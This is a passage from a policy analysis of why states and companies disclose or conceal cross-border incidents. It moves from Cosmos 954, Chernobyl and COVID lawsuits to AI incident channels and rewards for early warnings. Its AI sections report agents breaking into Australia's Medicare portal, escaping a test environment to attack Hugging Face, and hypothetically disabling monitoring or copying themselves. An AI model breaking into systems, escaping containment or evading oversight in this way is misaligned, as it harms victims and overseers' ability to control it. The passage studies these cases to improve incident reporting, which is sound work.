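In the earlier example, with q at 0.6, the state needed an inducement of $280 million. The table adds liability to that example.

| How liability works | Claims after prompt notice (L) | Claims after exposed concealment (M) | Inducement needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0 | 0 | $280 million |
| The same either way | $500 million | $500 million | $480 million |
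| Claimants can prove only half without the notice | $500 million | $250 million | $630 million |
| Prompt notice halves the claims | $250 million | $500 million | $230 million |
| Concealment doubles the claims | $500 million | $1 billion | $180 million |

A liability rule that charges a state the same sum whether or not it reports discourages reporting, because a state that stays silent has a chance of paying nothing. Liability encourages reporting only if qM is greater than L, where L is the sum a state pays if it reports, M is the sum it pays if it stays silent and is held liable, and q is the probability that a silent state is held liable. Here, M must be more than about 1.67 times L.

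### Cosmos 954

On 24 January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. All but two of the fragments Canada recovered were radioactive, some lethally. The Canadian statement of claim, reproduced in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), describes what the Soviet Union disclosed and when.

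The Soviet Union gave Canada no warning before the satellite came down. Later that day its ambassador told Canadian officials that Moscow had expected the re-entry and had thought some parts might fall near the Aleutian Islands. He said the reactor's design should ensure its complete destruction, predicted only "insignificant local pollution" and offered to send specialists. Canada, which had already accepted American help, replied that it urgently needed answers about the reactor, and it repeated its questions several times. The Soviet embassy gave some information on 21 March and more on 31 May, four months after the crash.

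Canada spent almost C$14 million on the search and clean-up. It claimed C$6,041,174.70, which, according to *After the Fall*, covered only costs beyond what it would have paid for staff and equipment anyway. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half the claim, without expressly acknowledging liability.

The Soviet note of 31 May shows why a government might hesitate to be open. Canada wrote that the note had helped it decide what to do about the debris, but it also cited the note and a Soviet scientist's statement to a UN subcommittee as admissions that the debris was Soviet.

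These admissions probably added little to Moscow's liability. One fragment had Cyrillic lettering, and under a 1972 convention a state is absolutely liable for damage that its space objects cause on the ground, so Canada didn't have to prove fault. Canada complained about the lack of warning, but it claimed only clean-up costs and nothing extra for the silence. In the terms of the rule, q was close to one and M was about equal to L. Liability therefore gave Moscow little reason either to warn Canada or to keep quiet.

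### Chernobyl

The 1986 Chernobyl accident caused much larger losses abroad, but no government brought a formal claim against the Soviet Union. Some, including Britain's, reserved the right to do so. The Soviet Union had not joined either existing treaty on nuclear liability, and no counterpart to the space convention made it liable without fault. Claimants would have had to show that it had broken a general duty, and no court could hear the case without Soviet consent.

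To claim compensation from Moscow, European governments would have had to prove which losses the Chernobyl fallout had caused. They set different limits for radioactivity in food, so Moscow could have argued that some of them had destroyed harmless produce. Governments with their own reactors had another reason not to claim, since a successful claim would have set a precedent for claims against them if they had an accident.

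Farmers therefore turned to their own governments. West Germany compensated growers and dairy farmers, and Sweden paid reindeer herders for meat too contaminated to sell. Britain restricted the movement of sheep on thousands of upland farms and paid farmers a small sum for each animal tested. It did not lift the last restrictions until 2012.

### The lawsuits over COVID-19

Plaintiffs have filed almost 30 lawsuits against China and Chinese institutions in American courts over the pandemic, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *U.S. Covid Lawsuits Against China* (2025). Missouri's suit, filed in April 2020, accused China of letting the virus spread and of hoarding masks and other protective equipment. American law generally protects foreign states from lawsuits over governmental acts but not commercial ones, so an appeals court allowed only the hoarding claim to proceed.

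China did not appear in court, and on 7 March 2025 a federal judge awarded Missouri $24,488,825,457 by default. Missouri's expert had estimated that the hoarding would cost the state $8.04 billion in tax revenue by 2051. The judge added about $123 million for overpriced equipment and tripled the total under antitrust law. Transnational Litigation Blog's *The $24 Billion Judgment Against China in Missouri’s COVID Suit* calls the damages calculations "fanciful", with good reason, because the judgment doesn't separate the effect of hoarding from other causes, such as Missouri's late stay-at-home order.

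Missouri could not recover damages for the concealment itself, but the judge treated it as part of the hoarding scheme. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *Memorandum and Judgment* (2025) cites China's first public announcement, on 31 December 2019, which reported no obvious signs that the virus was spreading between people. It also cites steps officials had already taken, such as closing schools and quarantining doctors, as evidence that they knew otherwise. An official reading this might worry that both warnings and sensible precautions can become evidence, but the judge held the announcement against China because it was false, and an accurate one would have been much less useful to Missouri.

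The judge also accepted Missouri's evidence, which went unchallenged, and treated all nine defendants as one. Evidence that doctors and officials in Wuhan knew something does not prove that Beijing knew it too, and the blog cites a 2020 American intelligence report that local officials had hidden information from the central government.

Mississippi won a default judgment of more than $25 billion in November 2025. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *New Developments in U.S. Covid Litigation Against China* (2025), the judge in that case also refused to award damages for the misrepresentations that preceded the hoarding, but he ordered the defendants not to conceal the essential facts of any health crisis likely to affect American supplies of protective equipment. Neither state is likely to collect much, because American law protects nearly all the defendants' property from seizure.

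Politicians have asked for far more. In June 2021 Donald Trump, then out of office, said China should pay $10 trillion to America and the world. Beijing replied that the politicians who had ignored people's lives and health were the ones to hold accountable, EastMojo (2021) reported. Beijing had called Missouri's lawsuit "very absurd", according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2025), and also threatened reciprocal countermeasures.

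In April 2025 Wuhan's city government and two scientific institutions sued Missouri for defamation in a Wuhan court. They say in their complaint, quoted in Transnational Litigation Blog's *China's Covid Countersuit*, that China "promptly reported the situation". The court formally accepted the case in November 2026, and the plaintiffs want 356.44 billion yuan (about $53 billion), according to The Straits Times' *Chinese court hears COVID defamation case against US state of Missouri* (2026). *China Hires Top U.S. Law Firm* (Wong, 2026) reports that Hubei province has hired an American law firm to fight the Missouri judgment. The two court systems may therefore produce opposite official accounts of when China gave its warning.

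### Whether liability deters disclosure

None of these cases gives much support to the idea that fear of claims prevents the first warning. The Soviet Union kept quiet about Chernobyl although no liability treaty bound it. Officials in Wuhan were suppressing information before anyone had sued. Habitual secrecy and officials' fears for their careers explain those silences better.

Liability more plausibly affects what a state discloses later, especially about the cause. The Transnational Litigation Blog suggests that China stayed out of American courts partly because defending itself would have meant handing over evidence about the outbreak. The Missouri judgment cites an American government finding that China still resists sharing information about the virus's origins. Evidence of a laboratory leak would strengthen claims against China, so the lawsuits give it one more reason to withhold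 such information. But a leak would also be politically humiliating, so China might have been just as secretive if nobody had sued.

The main argument for liability is that companies and governments have more reason to prevent damage abroad if they expect to pay for it. Fewer accidents may be worth some lost warnings. The International Law Commission prefers prevention because compensation often cannot undo the damage. Mississippi's attorney general, Lynn Fitch, made a similar argument when she said that China's conduct called for "a historic penalty to achieve deterrence", according to the Magnolia Tribune's *Magnolia Mornings* (2025).

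Liability can also punish silence directly. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and dozens of sailors died. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice found that Albania must have known about the minefield and should have warned the ships. It ordered Albania to pay Britain £843,947. This is the clearest precedent for making a state pay for failing to warn, but Albania did not settle the debt for more than 40 years, and a penalty adds little to M if a government doesn't expect to pay it.

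There is very little direct evidence about how states respond to liability. The meningitis study compared reporting across many countries before and after the incentives changed, but serious cross-border accidents are too rare for a similar comparison. Governments also seldom record that they kept quiet to avoid a claim. The arguments that liability causes silence and that it can prevent silence therefore both rest mostly on reasoning about incentives.

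### Separating the warning from the blame

One way to protect a state that gives warning is to bar claimants from using the warning as proof of fault. Under the American Clean Water Act, prosecutors generally cannot use a person's required report of an oil spill against that person in a criminal case. In aviation, the standards under the 1944 Chicago Convention separate accident investigations from the assignment of blame and restrict the release of some records, such as cockpit recordings. The IHR and the 1986 notification treaty contain no comparable rule for a state's notice. Such a rule would help only in part, because claimants could still use the notice to find other evidence. The rule should not protect false notices, or a government could mislead its neighbours without consequence.

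Treaties on nuclear accidents and oil spills from tankers already cap liability. A cap lowers L, but if it also lowers M by the same amount, the state still does better by hiding the accident. The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 deals with this problem by removing the cap for a company that fails to report a spill as required. A treaty could apply the same rule to accidents that cross borders. If L were capped at $500 million and concealment exposed the operator to the full $1 billion of damage, the inducement in the example would fall to $180 million.

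Treaties also provide for pooled compensation. Under the international oil pollution funds, companies that receive oil by sea pay to compensate victims of tanker spills. The Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, in force since 2015, adds public money from its member states when the damage exceeds the operator's share. These pools make victims less dependent on the polluter's wealth, but they can weaken the polluter's reason to take care. A pool could limit this moral hazard by recovering its money from anyone who concealed the accident.

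Reducing a state's liability when it gives prompt notice would reward speed most directly, but no treaty in force appears to do this. The Cosmos settlement gave the Soviet Union more modest protection by letting it pay without admitting liability. That made the dispute easier to end, but it could not have encouraged a warning because Canada had not offered those terms before the crash.

### Cross-border damage from AI

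The International Law Commission's articles apply only to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". An explosion at an AI-controlled chemical plant would qualify if it poisoned a river in the next country. If an AI system emptied bank accounts abroad, the articles probably would not apply. An AI system that broke into a foreign power grid and cut off a hospital's electricity would be a harder case, because the physical harm would come at the end of a chain of digital steps. The *Corfu Channel* judgment may fill some of this gap, because it bars a state from knowingly letting others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights, whether or not the harm is physical.

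Private companies develop most advanced AI, and a state is not automatically responsible for what they do. But in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice found that a state can be responsible for failing to take the regulatory measures needed to limit private companies' emissions. By analogy, a state that failed to regulate a dangerous frontier AI developer might be responsible for the damage that developer causes abroad. It would be harder, however, to say what due diligence requires of a state regulating a new AI model than of one regulating greenhouse gases, whose effects scientists have studied for decades.

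A warning could also be more valuable as evidence after an AI incident than it was after Cosmos 954. The satellite's wreckage had Cyrillic lettering on it, but a digital attack leaves no wreckage, and victims may be unable to prove which model was involved or where it was running. A government that told them would be supplying the evidence their claim lacked. This resembles the third case in the table, where claimants can prove only half their losses without the notice and the state needs the largest inducement to report.

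## What states now gain by reporting an AI incident

In September 2026 Australia learned from OpenAI, an American company, that one of the company's AI agents had broken into a government computer system almost three months earlier. The agency that ran the system had apparently noticed nothing.

### The Medicare breach

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament in November. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and took both public and non-public data.

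| Step | Date in 2026 | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaches the portal | 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | |
| OpenAI's security team has a record of the breach | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | At least 29 days |
| Staff see the e-mail | 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | About 35 hours |
| Staff confirm the weakness in the portal | 15 September | Four days |
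| The prime minister's office and national cyber officials learn of it | About 19 September | Four days |

OpenAI found the breach by going back over "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". For up to 54 days, the company may not have known there was anything to report, and only better monitoring could have shortened that period. For the next 29 days, however, OpenAI knew about the breach while Australia did not. OpenAI may have spent some of that time checking what the agent had done.

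The last nine days of the delay occurred on Australia's side. OpenAI had written to an address where the public reports security flaws. Staff found the message in a daily review of the inbox, but a weekend passed before they began to check it.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI took "way too long" to disclose the Medicare hack (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*). He also described the hack in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's Sam Altman about the late disclosure (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). The complaint was fair, but Services Australia has been slower itself. An audit found that it reported 117 of 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator 50 days or more after learning of them (iTnews, *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*).

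### Which duties applied

The United States probably had no treaty obligation to warn Australia, since the break-in involved neither disease nor radiation and did no physical damage. The American government also could not have warned Australia until OpenAI told it about the breach.

National law did not clearly require OpenAI to tell Australia either. Australia's data breach scheme puts the duty to notify on the organisation that holds personal information, not on the intruder, and OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the agent reached personal information or patient records. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". But the Act defines such incidents largely in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, and the reports go to the state's emergency office, not to foreign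 victims. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, by the law firm Sparke Helmore, calls break-ins by AI models a new and evolving category of risk. The Australian government plans a dedicated AI safety law for 2027, and the breach has strengthened the case for it.

### What OpenAI got for telling

OpenAI received no money, legal protection or help in return for its e-mail. Instead, it offered to brief Services Australia's security staff and supply evidence. By contrast, a government facing an epidemic needs doctors and laboratories, which foreigners can offer. When an AI agent breaks into a system abroad, the victim needs the help, and the developer can mostly expect a public rebuke. In the rule given at the start, A is close to zero.

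OpenAI had already disclosed a larger break-in that summer. On 21 July it reported that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and found in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported. The suit concerns the attack and not the announcement, but disclosing the attack did not spare OpenAI a lawsuit.

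OpenAI nevertheless went on publishing cases of misbehaving agents, 19 of them by mid-October according to Fortune. It may have expected its staff, outside investigators or the victims to reveal the facts anyway, and judged that concealment would look worse. If so, the probability of discovery (q) and the penalty for concealment (P) were enough to induce disclosure without any reward. A government that keeps a military AI programme secret would face a much lower q.

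### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two main frontier AI states, have agreed to warn each other directly. Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that their last official talks on AI had been in May 2024, and that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal did not include chip export controls.

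The leaders accepted the idea during Xi's state visit later that week. The White House fact sheet, quoted by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, which the White House said both sides had agreed to use. The Chinese government's version uses "AI" throughout (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Otherwise the two texts match closely, and neither mentions any benefit for the side that sends a warning.

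Bessent gave the fullest official account of the dialogue's purpose on 10 November, in remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and confirmed that they had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents. Shared testing methods could help both countries, but Bessent did not offer them as a reward for reporting incidents.

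Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent stressed the next day that the two had agreed to keep people involved in major military decisions. Neither article mentions the incident channel. The military agreement may prevent some accidents, but it does not oblige either government to reveal one.

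### What the two governments left open

The public texts do not define an "incident". The American proposal in September concerned incidents that threaten national security, and by November Bessent was speaking of "serious" ones. The Medicare incident might not have qualified under either description, since OpenAI found no sign that its agent had touched patient records. A high threshold would keep trivial messages out of the channel, but it would also exclude the small failures that could show, months ahead, what a more capable agent might do. A low threshold would require officials to report dozens of cases a year, many of them embarrassing to their countries' companies.

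It is also unclear what a warning must contain, as Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. A message that an agent has escaped is of limited use without details of what the agent can do and which systems it has reached. But those details could also help a rival's military or AI companies.

According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the governments have not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The Medicare e-mail shows why staffing matters. A warning about a fast-moving agent might be worthless after 35 hours in an inbox.

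As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the channel was working. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, an obvious occasion to settle the details. But American officials have limited how far they will go. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A shared threshold and a contact point would fall well short of global governance, but payments or legal protection for the reporting state would need a much more formal agreement.

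### When avoiding a misunderstanding is enough

A state that uses the channel can therefore hope that the other side will not mistake an accident for an attack and will help to contain it.

The first could be worth a great deal. Suppose an American agent escapes from a test and disrupts a Chinese power grid. If Beijing traces the intrusion to the United States and has heard nothing, it may assume that Washington ordered it. Let m be the chance of that mistake after Beijing discovers the incident by itself, and D the cost to the United States of Beijing's response. Let n be the chance that Beijing receives a warning and still believes the attack was deliberate. The United States does better by reporting when:

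R + A + (qm − n)D > (1 − q)C − qP

In the earlier example, with q at 0.6, the state needed an inducement of $280 million. If D is $10 billion, m is 10 percent and n is 2 percent, the new term is (0.06 − 0.02) × $10 billion, or $400 million, and the state will report without any reward. If n is instead 5 percent, the term falls to $100 million and the state still needs an inducement of $180 million. If n is above 6 percent, the warning makes a dangerous response more likely than silence would.

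So the value of the channel depends heavily on whether each side believes the other. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that experts see room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, but count mistrust among the obstacles. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, want regular contact to begin before a crisis. This is sensible because a government that has received several accurate warnings about minor incidents has more reason to believe a warning about a major one, which lowers n.

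Reporting brings this benefit only when the incident could be mistaken for an attack. If thieves copy a Chinese company's model, or an AI agent disables the monitoring inside an American laboratory, the other government has nothing to retaliate for. An early warning may help that government most in such cases, since a stolen model could be used against anyone. But the reporting state also gains least from these reports and reveals most about its own weaknesses.

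Help with containment has a narrower use. An escaped agent might be running on rented computers in China, where only the Chinese authorities could order the owner to switch them off. The United States would want to ask quickly, because each hour of delay might let the agent copy itself elsewhere. But the Chinese authorities would have their own reasons to stop the agent as soon as they learned of it, whoever told them. As with disaster relief, help that would come anyway gives a state little reason to report, except to get it sooner.

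### Proposals for a fuller arrangement

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has proposed a voluntary channel that would carry only communication, so that neither side gained an advantage. That limit probably makes the channel acceptable to two rivals, since neither would want to fund the other's AI industry or excuse its mistakes. But it also means, almost by definition, that the channel offers no inducement to report. The proposal suits incidents that might start a conflict, but does little to encourage a government to report those it could keep to itself.

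Gomez and colleagues (April 2026) address the missing threshold by proposing an eight-criterion test for when an AI incident calls for international escalation. The IHR's four questions serve a similar purpose for health events. Written criteria would make it harder for a government to claim afterwards that it had not thought an incident serious. But the criteria would not give the government a reason to apply the test honestly, especially if the evidence were on the servers of one of its own companies.

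Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, favours having governments agree on crisis arrangements beforehand. Governments have already done this for radiation accidents through the nuclear assistance convention. For AI, they could agree on duty officers, the minimum content of a warning and when to tell the public. The timing of public announcements mattered in Canberra, where government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

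Governments could also agree not to use a warning as evidence against the state that sent it, which would provide some of the protection missing from the US–China texts. Washington and Beijing have not announced such an agreement. If either warned the other about an AI incident today, it would have to rely on the other's goodwill in using the information.

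## Compute, technical help and compensation as rewards for early AI warnings

The United States and China have agreed on a channel for AI warnings but have offered each other nothing for using it. Researchers have spent several years proposing what countries with advanced AI could give others in return for cooperating on safety. Most of these proposals would reward a government for joining an agreement, and very few for reporting that something had gone wrong.

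### Proposals to trade AI benefits for safety

Many of these proposals copy the nuclear bargain. In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed spreading the peaceful uses of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained a right to civilian nuclear technology.

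*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) proposes something similar for AI. The United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe systems and keep dangerous ones from states outside the agreement. The benefits would compensate members for the burden of regulation, and could include subsidised access to models, computing capacity or cash. The group could expel a member that broke the rules and cut it off from advanced chips. A government would receive nothing extra for reporting an accident, and might hesitate if the report showed that its regulation had failed.

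*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) is the fullest survey of what countries could share: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and a portion of the profits. Governments could make any of these conditional on following safety protocols, which might include channels for sharing information. These benefits too would mainly reward general participation. They would encourage a state to report an incident only if the agreement treated concealment as a breach that could lose the state its benefits.

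Other proposals also focus on membership. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to countries poorly served by the market. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI*, considers AI versions of the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty and asks how to encourage states to take part. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, adds a penalty for staying out, under which certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

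Most proposals that reward reporting are for people and companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that promises "protections, incentives, and assistance" to individuals who reveal hidden chips, secret data centres or banned training. Such a reward would raise q, the chance that others discover what a government is hiding. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) suggests that Indian telecom companies could be protected from liability if they report in good faith, and could also receive anonymised lessons from other companies' incidents. Governments could offer each other much the same things, but a state also needs a reason to accept the diplomatic and commercial damage of a public failure.

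### Paying in compute

Compute, the chips and data-centre time that advanced AI needs, is an obvious reward because so many governments want it. A supplier can hand over chips or give cloud access to chips in its own data centres. American cloud companies could provide that access, or several governments could pay for a shared pool, much as European states share the physics laboratory CERN. The United States, Britain and the European Union already run public computing schemes, though mainly for their own researchers.

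Cloud access is much easier to control than hardware. Providers already count chip-hours to bill their customers, so they can cap, reduce or end a customer's use. They can offer ready-made tools instead of direct control of the chips, and Dennis and colleagues suggest that they could also classify a customer's work to check that nobody is training a dangerous model. A supplier cannot control chips in the recipient's own building unless the manufacturer has built in controls, which still need a good deal of research. O'Keefe warns that a state could leave the agreement and keep the compute and models it had received, which is a strong reason not to offer hardware as a reward.

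Offering compute as a reward is particularly risky when the recipient has just lost control of an AI system. If a laboratory's agent escaped because its monitoring was poor, 10,000 more chips would let the laboratory train a stronger agent under the same poor monitoring. The escaped agent might also have stolen the passwords of the staff who would manage the new account. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the United States could use AI benefits in diplomacy, suggests allowing recipients to run existing models but not to train new ones. That would stop the laboratory from using the chips to train a stronger agent, but an escaped agent with stolen passwords could still use the account to run copies of itself. A safer arrangement would limit the account to an approved list of models and open it only after outside specialists had confirmed that the agent was contained. The delay would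 hardly weaken the inducement if the promise was firm, since a year of compute is worth nearly as much three months later.

The supplier's power to withdraw access also makes the reward less attractive. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country may come to depend on foreign AI, and that the supplier may then threaten to cut off access over unrelated policies. If a government thinks there is an even chance of losing access halfway through the year, it will value the year's compute at three-quarters of the price.

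### What ten thousand chips are worth

Ten thousand chips running for a year provide 87.6 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, a common round figure, those hours are worth about $175 million, but prices are now higher. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two prices for the H100, an older Nvidia chip that companies still rent widely. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) covers two newer chips.

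| Chip | Price per hour | 10,000 chips for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Round figure | $2.00 | $175 million |
| H100, actual rentals, October 2026 | $2.74 | $240 million |
| H100, median advertised price, October 2026 | $3.53 | $309 million |
| B200, implied price, late November 2026 | $9.52 | $834 million |
| B300, implied price, late November 2026 | $10.85 | $950 million |

In the example from the first section, a state that would lose $1 billion by reporting needed an inducement of $280 million. A year's use of 10,000 H100s, at the price customers pay, is worth $40 million less than that, while a year's use of 10,000 B200s is worth almost three times what the state needs. An agreement should therefore promise a sum of money or an amount of computing work rather than a number of chips, whose value depends heavily on the model.

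The sum of $240 million is small for a leading developer. Dennis and colleagues put the cost of the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 at $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra at $191 million, and cite a forecast that a single training run could cost $1 billion by 2027. Microsoft said in January 2025 that it would invest about $80 billion in AI data centres in that financial year, so $240 million would have covered little more than a day of that investment.

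Disclosure could cost such a developer far more than the reward. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue would lose about $4.2 billion if it had to withdraw its main model for a month after reporting an incident. If C includes only this loss, and q and P stay at 60 percent and $200 million, the inducement would have to be about $1.56 billion, and the H100s would cover only 15 percent of it. A small developer with $200 million in yearly revenue would lose about $17 million from a withdrawal of the same length, so the same reward would be worth 14 times its loss.

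A supplier could also use compute as a penalty. Suppose a state already receives $240 million of cloud access a year and would lose a year of it for concealing an incident. P then rises from $200 million to $440 million, and the inducement needed in the original example falls from $280 million to $136 million. Offering the $240 million as a reward instead would lower it to $40 million, because a state that hides an incident always forgoes the reward but loses existing access only if others find out. But with the threat, unlike the reward, no state can gain compute by inventing an incident.

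### Technical help

A government facing an AI emergency may need specialists to work out what an agent did, which systems it entered and whether copies are still running. It may also need patches for the weaknesses the agent used, and information about similar attacks elsewhere. It might want early access to models that can find flaws in its software before an attacker does. *Sharing the AI Windfall* lists cybersecurity assistance among the benefits the United States could offer. It also describes ways to limit shared models, such as offering an older or narrower model, monitoring its use or making it run more slowly.

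This kind of help is cheaper than a year of compute and more useful on the first day. The helpers also benefit by learning how the incident happened. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose that the two governments consult after an incident and review it together. A government that wanted the other side's expertise might see the review as a reward, though their summary does not present it as one.

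Patches and threat information make weak rewards, however, because it would be irresponsible to withhold them from anyone, and help that comes anyway, like disaster relief, does little to encourage reporting. If an AI agent is spreading through widely used software, the supplier of the patch wants every country to install it, including one that hid the first break-in. The United States similarly shares satellite position data with other governments, including China, because a collision in orbit could harm everyone.

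A funder could still reserve some kinds of help for governments that report promptly. A specialist team with limited staff, for example, could go to those countries first. A supplier that was not yet ready to release a defensive model widely could also give those governments early access. But a model that finds flaws in order to fix them can also find flaws to exploit, so the supplier would have to trust the recipient.

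Helpers would also see secrets, because to investigate an escape properly they may need the agent's logs, the model itself, details of how the developer trained it and a map of the networks it reached. If the agent worked for a military or intelligence agency, helpers could learn what the agency had asked it to do. Even remote access to a defensive model reveals secrets, because a government that uses a foreign company's model to check its power grid shows that company where the grid is weak.

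Exposing these secrets is the harm from accepting help, K, which probably mattered in the *Kursk* rescue as well. Suppose a small country values forensic help at $60 million and puts K at $10 million, so the offer is worth $50 million to it. A frontier AI state might value the same help at only $20 million, because it has its own specialists, and put K at $500 million, because its most valuable models would be exposed. It would decline the help, so the offer would give it no reason to warn others.

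Governments could lower K by agreeing on confidentiality in advance, as they did for nuclear accidents. The country with the incident could also run the helpers' software on its own computers and pass on only the results. This would protect its models but make the findings less reliable, since the government could choose what to analyse.

### Compensation

A government can spend compensation on anything, but paying it requires a source of money, a list of eligible losses and a way to check claims.

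Frontier developers are the most natural source of money, just as oil companies pay into the funds for tanker spills and vaccine makers pay for the flu network. If they together spent $200 billion a year on compute, a 0.2 percent levy would raise $400 million, enough for one payment of $280 million a year and some smaller ones. Dennis and colleagues describe a global fund that developers and frontier AI states could pay into, though they intend it for development, not incidents. They also discuss the "Windfall Clause", under which AI companies would promise part of their profits above a very high threshold. That money might come too late, since a serious incident could happen long before any company earned that much.

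Contributions from governments would be less dependable. In 2023 only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the UN target for foreign aid, and O'Keefe notes that arms-control agreements have often been short of money. *Sharing the AI Windfall* mentions another possible benefit, disaster insurance that the United States could offer on favourable terms. An insurer, unlike a fund with a flat levy, could charge more where developers had poor safety records.

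A compensation fund could most easily cover losses that are simple to document. The costs of shutting down a data centre, hiring investigators and rebuilding damaged systems appear in invoices, and a hospital that turned patients away because an AI agent disabled its computers can show how long they were down. Losses from cancelled contracts, a falling share price or foreign bans on a country's AI products are much harder to measure. These are the losses most likely to keep a government silent, but customers may have good reason to leave after an incident, and in that case a fund that replaced the lost sales would be protecting a dangerous product.

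A reasonable compromise would cover most of the cost of containing the incident and pay a fixed weekly sum while foreign governments restrict the reporting country's other AI products. It would pay nothing for lost sales of the model that failed. This would leave some of C uncovered, which would also give the developer a reason to be careful.

The fund could check a claim by comparing the developer's logs with the cloud provider's billing records and the victims' records, since the logs may have been altered by an agent or by a developer that wants to look prompt or innocent. Developers could deposit tamper-evident copies of their logs with an outside body as they went along, which would also help show when staff first saw the warning signs. A full investigation could still take months, so the fund would have to pay part of the money early and recover it if the claim proved false.

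### Which governments the rewards would suit

The United States and China have the most dangerous incidents to report but need a reward least. They have their own compute and specialists, the likely payments are small next to their developers' spending, and neither wants the other to examine its models. Extra compute might be worth more than its market price to China, which cannot buy the most advanced American chips, but the United States is unwilling to sell them and would presumably be unwilling to offer them as a reward. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, which proposes the communication-only channel described in the previous section, says American officials may worry that China would demand concessions for taking part, as it has over earlier arrangements. If there were a reward, the two governments could argue about its size and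 never open the channel.

Rewards make more sense for states with smaller developers or with data centres that belong to foreign companies. These states have incidents to report, and $240 million of compute could add substantially to what they have. Dennis and colleagues mention companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates that were trying to reach the frontier. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, recommends that the United States continue to work with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia on secure data centres. Such agreements could include a duty to report incidents and set the reward for a prompt report.

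Before they can warn other countries, many of these governments need a way to learn about incidents. A survey of 20 countries outside the two leading powers, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), found only three legal provisions that set both a deadline for reporting an incident and a consequence for missing it, and two of those came from the European Union. A reward to the national treasury would do little to produce early warnings if the company running the data centre had no reason to tell the government.

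States that are victims or first observers have little to lose by speaking up. They may be embarrassed about weak security, as Australia might have been over the Medicare breach, but the model that caused the damage is not theirs. They mainly need help to recognise what has happened and repair it, so an offer of forensic analysis suits them well. They may also be the first to see an incident that a frontier AI state is hiding. Because that raises q, monitoring tools and small rewards for observers may be worth funding, even though none of the money would go to the state with the most to disclose.

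### Export controls as an obstacle

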